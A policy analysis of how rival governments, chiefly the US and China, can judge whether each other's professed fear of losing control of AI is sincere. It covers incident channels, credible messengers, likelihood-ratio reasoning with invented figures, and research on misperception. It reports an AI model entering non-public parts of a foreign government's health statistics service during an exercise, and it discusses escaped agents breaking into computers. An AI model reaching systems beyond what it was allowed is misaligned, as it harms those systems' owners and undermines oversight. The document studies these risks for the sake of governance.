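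Inspection can still support a warning. If American officials said they had stopped a training run after it produced something alarming, Chinese inspectors could confirm that the chips had gone idle. But developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers includes one on how much this threatens governments' ability to control AI through computing power, and on possible countermeasures.

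### Which outsiders each side would believe

If rivals won't show each other their evidence, a third party could examine it. Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that a neutral mediator may be the wrong choice. Suppose a mediator tells one side that its opponent is ready to fight. A mediator who wants only peace would say this whether or not it was true, because a frightened side makes concessions. But if the mediator favours the side it is advising, it wouldn't want that side to concede needlessly, so its warning is believable. In June 1999 Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, helped persuade Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, to accept NATO's terms for ending the war over Kosovo. Russia had opposed the bombing, so Milošević had little reason to suspect its envoy of exaggerating NATO's resolve.

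By the same reasoning, someone who wants all AI development to slow down is a poor messenger to a government that doubts the danger. Beijing would be more likely to believe a warning from Chinese engineers who want China to win, and Washington one from an official who usually fights regulation.

This is a problem for the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He has warned about AI catastrophe for years, so a sceptical government can attribute the report's warnings to his views. The report's frank account of how much specialists disagree partly protects it from that charge. The United States still declined to endorse the 2026 edition.

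The United Nations has its own 40-member scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel therefore starts with more credibility in Beijing than in Washington. Its remit excludes military AI, a concern for both governments.

Both bodies mainly assess published research. They can establish what scientists broadly accept, and a government that professes far more fear than their assessments support should have to explain why. Neither can enter a laboratory as soon as an incident happens. A national testing institute with access to unreleased models could do more, especially if it reported a fault that its own side would rather hide. Britain's AI Security Institute is close to American companies and to Washington, so Beijing might dismiss its criticism of a Chinese model but take its criticism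 of an American one seriously.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators took Washington's offer to talk as evidence of weakness, because they thought it was motivated by fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described these meetings as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, held as part of their trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

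The presidents endorsed the plan during Xi's visit to Washington that week. They agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed their armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

The two governments described even this short agreement differently. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" that would next meet "in November 2026".

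Neither text defined an incident. Officials also disagreed about where the talks should lead. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On the day of Stan's report, Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed talks with Washington but repeated that the UN should be the main channel (*China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Xinhua, 2026).

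Someone on the Chinese negotiating side gave a fuller agenda to Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. According to its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the November session could settle what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model amounts to serious loss of control. It could also decide which incidents each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it does not. These are the right questions to settle if alerts are to be believable. A government that wanted only the prestige of a dialogue would have had less reason to bring up penalties, but an anonymous briefing does not commit Beijing to anything.

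### What November added

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted each country to be able to alert the other directly if its own models were involved in a serious incident, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed testing before release or human authority as subjects.

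Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first wording would cover a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles, but the second probably would not. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

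The new understanding is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is still weak evidence that either leader fears losing control of frontier AI, because generals who think their AI is perfectly obedient also want to decide when a war starts. An outsider also could not easily tell whether a human had approved a strike or merely watched it happen.

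BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, without explaining what these were. BigGo is a news aggregator, and Reuters' account of Bessent's interview does not mention that phrase. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained open. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad.

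It is unclear whether the two governments held a session of the dialogue in November. EconoTimes reported on the 17th that they had announced no separate date for one. A week later, the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the session as scheduled for that month, in a caption to Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*. The article proposed that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have announced a session or published any results. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the session, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

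### An alert worth believing

The incident channel could become a good source of evidence, but so far it is mostly a promise to call. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, what would trigger an alert or how the other side should respond. The channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

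In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Washington and Beijing need a similarly definite rule about which AI incidents to report, because when a state must report certain events, its rival can learn something from its silence. OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a rule had covered any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's computers, Washington would have had to report the incident, and Beijing could have asked Australia whether the report was complete.

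Outside witnesses limit what a government can hide. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI accident would produce no fallout, but an escaped agent that breaks into other people's computers leaves records on them. An escape that stays inside one company's network may have no witnesses except that company's employees.

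An alert would be more believable if it embarrassed the sender and asked for nothing. If the United States reported that an American model had escaped, China would find it hard to dismiss the report as a trick, unless Washington also demanded that China stop training. An American report about a Chinese model would look like an accusation, particularly since Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and cited them as a reason for America to keep its lead.

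Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, worries that one country could mistake another's technical accident for an attack. A country could also attack deliberately and blame a runaway AI. To be credible, an alert about a runaway AI would therefore have to include evidence that an attacker would hate to hand over, such as the agent's activity logs, the code it used and a list of every system it had entered. The receiving government could compare the list with its own records. If its engineers found a break-in that the sender had left out, the government should doubt the rest of the alert.

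## Combining the evidence into a judgement

A government judging a rival's professed fear will usually have several pieces of evidence of very different quality, such as a speech, a regulator's guidance and a law. It has to combine them into one estimate before it can decide what to do.

### How much each observation should count

An observation's *likelihood ratio* is its probability if the government is sincere divided by its probability if the government is not. If 60 percent of sincere governments would give a certain speech and 50 percent of insincere ones would too, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against sincerity.

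Suppose government A says it fears losing control of AI, and government B initially thinks A is equally likely to be sincere or pretending, so B's starting odds are 1 to 1. B multiplies these odds by the ratio for each thing it observes, then converts the result into a percentage. For example, odds of 3.6 to 1 mean a chance of 3.6 in 4.6, or 78 percent. All the figures below are invented.

| What A does | Chance if sincere | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | B's estimate afterwards |
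|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gives a speech** | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| **Warns its own officials in an internal document** | 80% | 40% | 2 | 71% |
| **Passes a law covering only companies** | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 78% |
| **Halts a state laboratory** | 12% | 2% | 6 | 96% |

The law is weak evidence because it leaves out A's own programmes and so fails one of the five tests for such laws. Halting the laboratory is much stronger evidence because almost no insincere government would do it, even though most sincere governments would not do it either. If A has taken only the first three steps, B's estimate is 78 percent.

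Nobody can measure these ratios, but writing them down shows analysts where they disagree. One analyst might give the internal document a ratio of 2, while another gives it 1.2, believing that A expected foreigners to read it. The second analyst's final estimate would be 68 percent, and both would know they needed to find out who the document was for. The starting estimate also matters. If B had begun at 20 percent, the first three observations would have raised its estimate only to 47 percent.

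Richards Heuer recommended a similar exercise without the multiplication in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The analyst lists the evidence in rows and the possible explanations in columns, asks how each piece of evidence changes the relative likelihood of the explanations, and deletes any evidence that does not help to tell them apart. An analyst using this method would probably delete many official speeches about AI.

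### Counting the same evidence twice

B can multiply the ratios only if each observation adds something new. Suppose A's speechwriter copied the warning from the internal document. Anyone who had read the document could have predicted the speech, whether or not A was sincere, so the speech adds nothing and its ratio falls to 1. The odds are then 2 times 1.5, or 3 to 1, and B's estimate falls from 78 to 75 percent.

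That error is small, but it grows with repetition. If B gave a ratio of 1.2 to each of ten speeches that repeated the same document, together they would seem to be slightly stronger evidence than halting a state laboratory. An analyst could make this mistake by counting China's three overlapping AI safety frameworks separately.

Signals often overlap only partly. The speech might repeat the document but add that A's leader personally approved the warning. B should then ask how much more probable the speech is from a sincere government than from an insincere one, given that the document already exists. This ratio might be 1.05 instead of 1.2.

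### When the estimate is high enough to act

B also has to decide whether to restrain its own AI development in return. Suppose that, compared with carrying on as before, B gains 10 if both sides hold back and loses 30 if A has deceived it. If the chance that A is sincere is *p*, reciprocating is worthwhile when 10*p* is greater than 30(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 75 percent. In general, the threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

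B's corrected estimate is exactly 75 percent, so B has no reason to prefer either choice. If B had counted the speech twice, it would have wrongly calculated an expected gain of 1.3 from reciprocating. A halt at the state laboratory would make the decision easy.

This calculation assumes that a sincere A will keep the bargain. But a government may go on racing despite its fear, or keep a bargain without being afraid because the terms suit it. If 90 percent of sincere governments and 20 percent of insincere ones would hold back, a 75 percent chance of sincerity gives only a 72.5 percent chance of restraint, just below the threshold. These figures are too rough for B to treat 72.5 and 75 percent as meaningfully different, so it should look for better evidence or a safer way to cooperate.

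B's own view of the technology also affects the threshold. If B's scientists persuaded it that AI was more dangerous than it had thought, B might value mutual restraint at 30 instead of 10. The threshold would then fall to 50 percent, even though B had learned nothing new about A's sincerity.

### Smaller steps that B can reverse

A shorter pause does not lower the threshold if it shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 15, B would still need to be 75 percent sure. To lower the threshold, the step has to shrink the loss proportionally more than the gain, which usually means that B must be able to detect cheating and restart quickly. Suppose each side idles a fifth of its largest data centres and lets inspectors visit every month. If B would gain 2 from this and lose only 2 before it caught A cheating, the threshold would be 50 percent.

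A small step can also help B learn whether A is sincere before B risks more. Suppose B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that A is sincere, and full restraint would have an expected loss of 6. B could instead begin with a trial that brings no gain itself and in which B loses 3 if A cheats, then move to full restraint only if A keeps the terms. If every insincere government would cheat during the trial, this plan is worth trying whenever the chance of sincerity is above 23 percent.

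A patient deceiver would behave well during the trial and cheat later, when it had more to gain. If half of insincere governments would do this, a clean trial would raise B's estimate only from 60 to 75 percent. B would have taken the risk of the trial and still be undecided about full restraint. B can improve the test by asking for something an unafraid government would hate to give up even briefly, such as work at its best military laboratory.

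### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Real observers often pay attention to the wrong things. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Her companion article, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

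She tested three accounts of how people infer a rival's intentions. One is that they look at costly actions, such as signing a treaty or withdrawing from a war. Another is that they look at changes in the rival's military strength. Her own account, which fitted the cases best, is that attention is selective. Leaders rely on their existing beliefs and vivid personal experience, while intelligence services rely on what they are good at measuring, usually weapons.

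Reagan responded to Soviet actions that required sacrifice, but he also repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of names, and was struck when people on them began to receive permits to leave the Soviet Union. He counted this among "real deeds from Moscow", though the permits required little sacrifice from Gorbachev compared with destroying missiles.

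The British prime minister Neville Chamberlain also relied on personal contact and on Hitler's private assurances. After Germany took over Austria in March 1938, he still thought that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would be against Hitler's policy. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to change the borders of eastern Europe. He based this partly on what Germans were telling one another in speeches, broadcasts and teaching. Yarhi-Milo did not set out to test which observers were right, but these cases suggest that a good impression formed in person is a poor guide to sincerity.

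American intelligence services had the opposite weakness. They inferred Soviet intentions mainly from Soviet forces, which they overestimated, and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan had changed his. George Tenet, who later headed the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". Some of the services' reasoning was also circular, which is another way of counting the same evidence twice. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then treated those estimates as evidence of Soviet intentions.

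The same division of labour would serve governments badly with AI. Intelligence services can count a rival's chips and data centres, but a government that fears AI may still build a lot of it, so the counts are poor evidence of whether its fear is sincere. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, so each has had several chances to form an impression of the other. Yarhi-Milo's cases are weaker evidence of how Beijing would read Washington, because all three concern democracies judging dictatorships. She found too little archival material to study the reverse.

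### Why the same concession divides hawks and doves

*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) used two survey experiments to test how ordinary Americans interpreted costly signals connected with the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the signals pushed Americans' opinions further apart.

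Different starting points alone would not normally cause hawks and doves to move further apart after seeing the same concession. Suppose a hawk puts the chance that a rival is sincere at 20 percent, a dove puts it at 60 percent, and both give the concession a likelihood ratio of 3. The hawk's estimate should rise to 43 percent and the dove's to 82 percent, so the gap barely changes. If the hawk dismisses the concession, giving it a ratio of 1, his estimate stays at 20 percent and the gap widens from 40 points to 62. He may have a good reason, such as evidence that the rival had to make the concession anyway. But Kertzer and colleagues found a pattern consistent with motivated scepticism, in which people look harder for faults in evidence they dislike.

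Experience does not seem to stop policymakers from judging signals by their own outlook. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), by Kertzer, Yarhi-Milo and Jonathan Renshon, reports a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected how resolved the members thought a state was. But how credible they found the signals depended on their outlook on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience.

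Discussing the evidence in a group may not help either. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Kertzer and three colleagues, found in a large experiment that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less when new information arrived. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by Kertzer, two of the same colleagues and Brad LeVeck, found that groups were as prone as individuals to reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it). Diverse groups did about as well as like-minded ones.

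Officials often advise one another to see things from the other side's point of view. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this on Chinese and American members of the public in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). Taking the rival's perspective changed the policies people preferred, but often towards escalation, perhaps because they imagined a more threatening rival.

None of these experiments was about fear of AI, but they suggest a precaution. Each analyst could write down, alone and in advance, the likelihood ratio he would assign to each of several things the rival might do. An analyst who wrote down a ratio of 6 in January for halting a state laboratory would find it harder to dismiss a halt in June.

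### Common mistakes and their symptoms

| Mistake | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| **Counting one signal several times** | A long list of official statements rests on a single document |
| **Treating a state as one mind** | A briefing says "Beijing believes" without naming a ministry, and explains disagreements between officials as a plan |
| **Reading every concession as a trick** | An analyst cannot name anything the rival could do that would change his mind |
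| **Trusting a personal impression** | A leader comes home from a summit convinced, but cannot say what the rival gave up |
| **Measuring what is easy to count** | Estimates of the rival's fear go up or down with its number of data centres |
| **Thinking the rival's policy is about oneself** | An official explains every foreign AI law as a response to his own country |
| **Confusing sincerity with truth** | Someone who thinks AI is safe concludes that anyone who warns about it is lying |
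| **Ignoring what did not happen** | A report lists the rival's speeches but not the cheap precautions it failed to take |

The American analysts who assessed nuclear winter in 1984 did not confuse sincerity with truth, but it is harder to avoid treating a state as one mind. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people commonly see others' behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is, because they want to fit unrelated events into a pattern. A text from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence warns of a similar bias among analysts who judge an explanation by how coherent it is. If China's internet regulator warns about runaway AI while its security minister leaves it off his list of dangers, the two offices' different jobs are a more likely explanation than a neat story about a plot to confuse foreigners.

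An analyst who suspects a trick is not necessarily mistaken. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* advises analysts to keep the possibility of deception open until they have good cause to reject it, since a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. But they have to be willing to reject it eventually. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its aggressive designs. In 2002, more than ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved, he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist.
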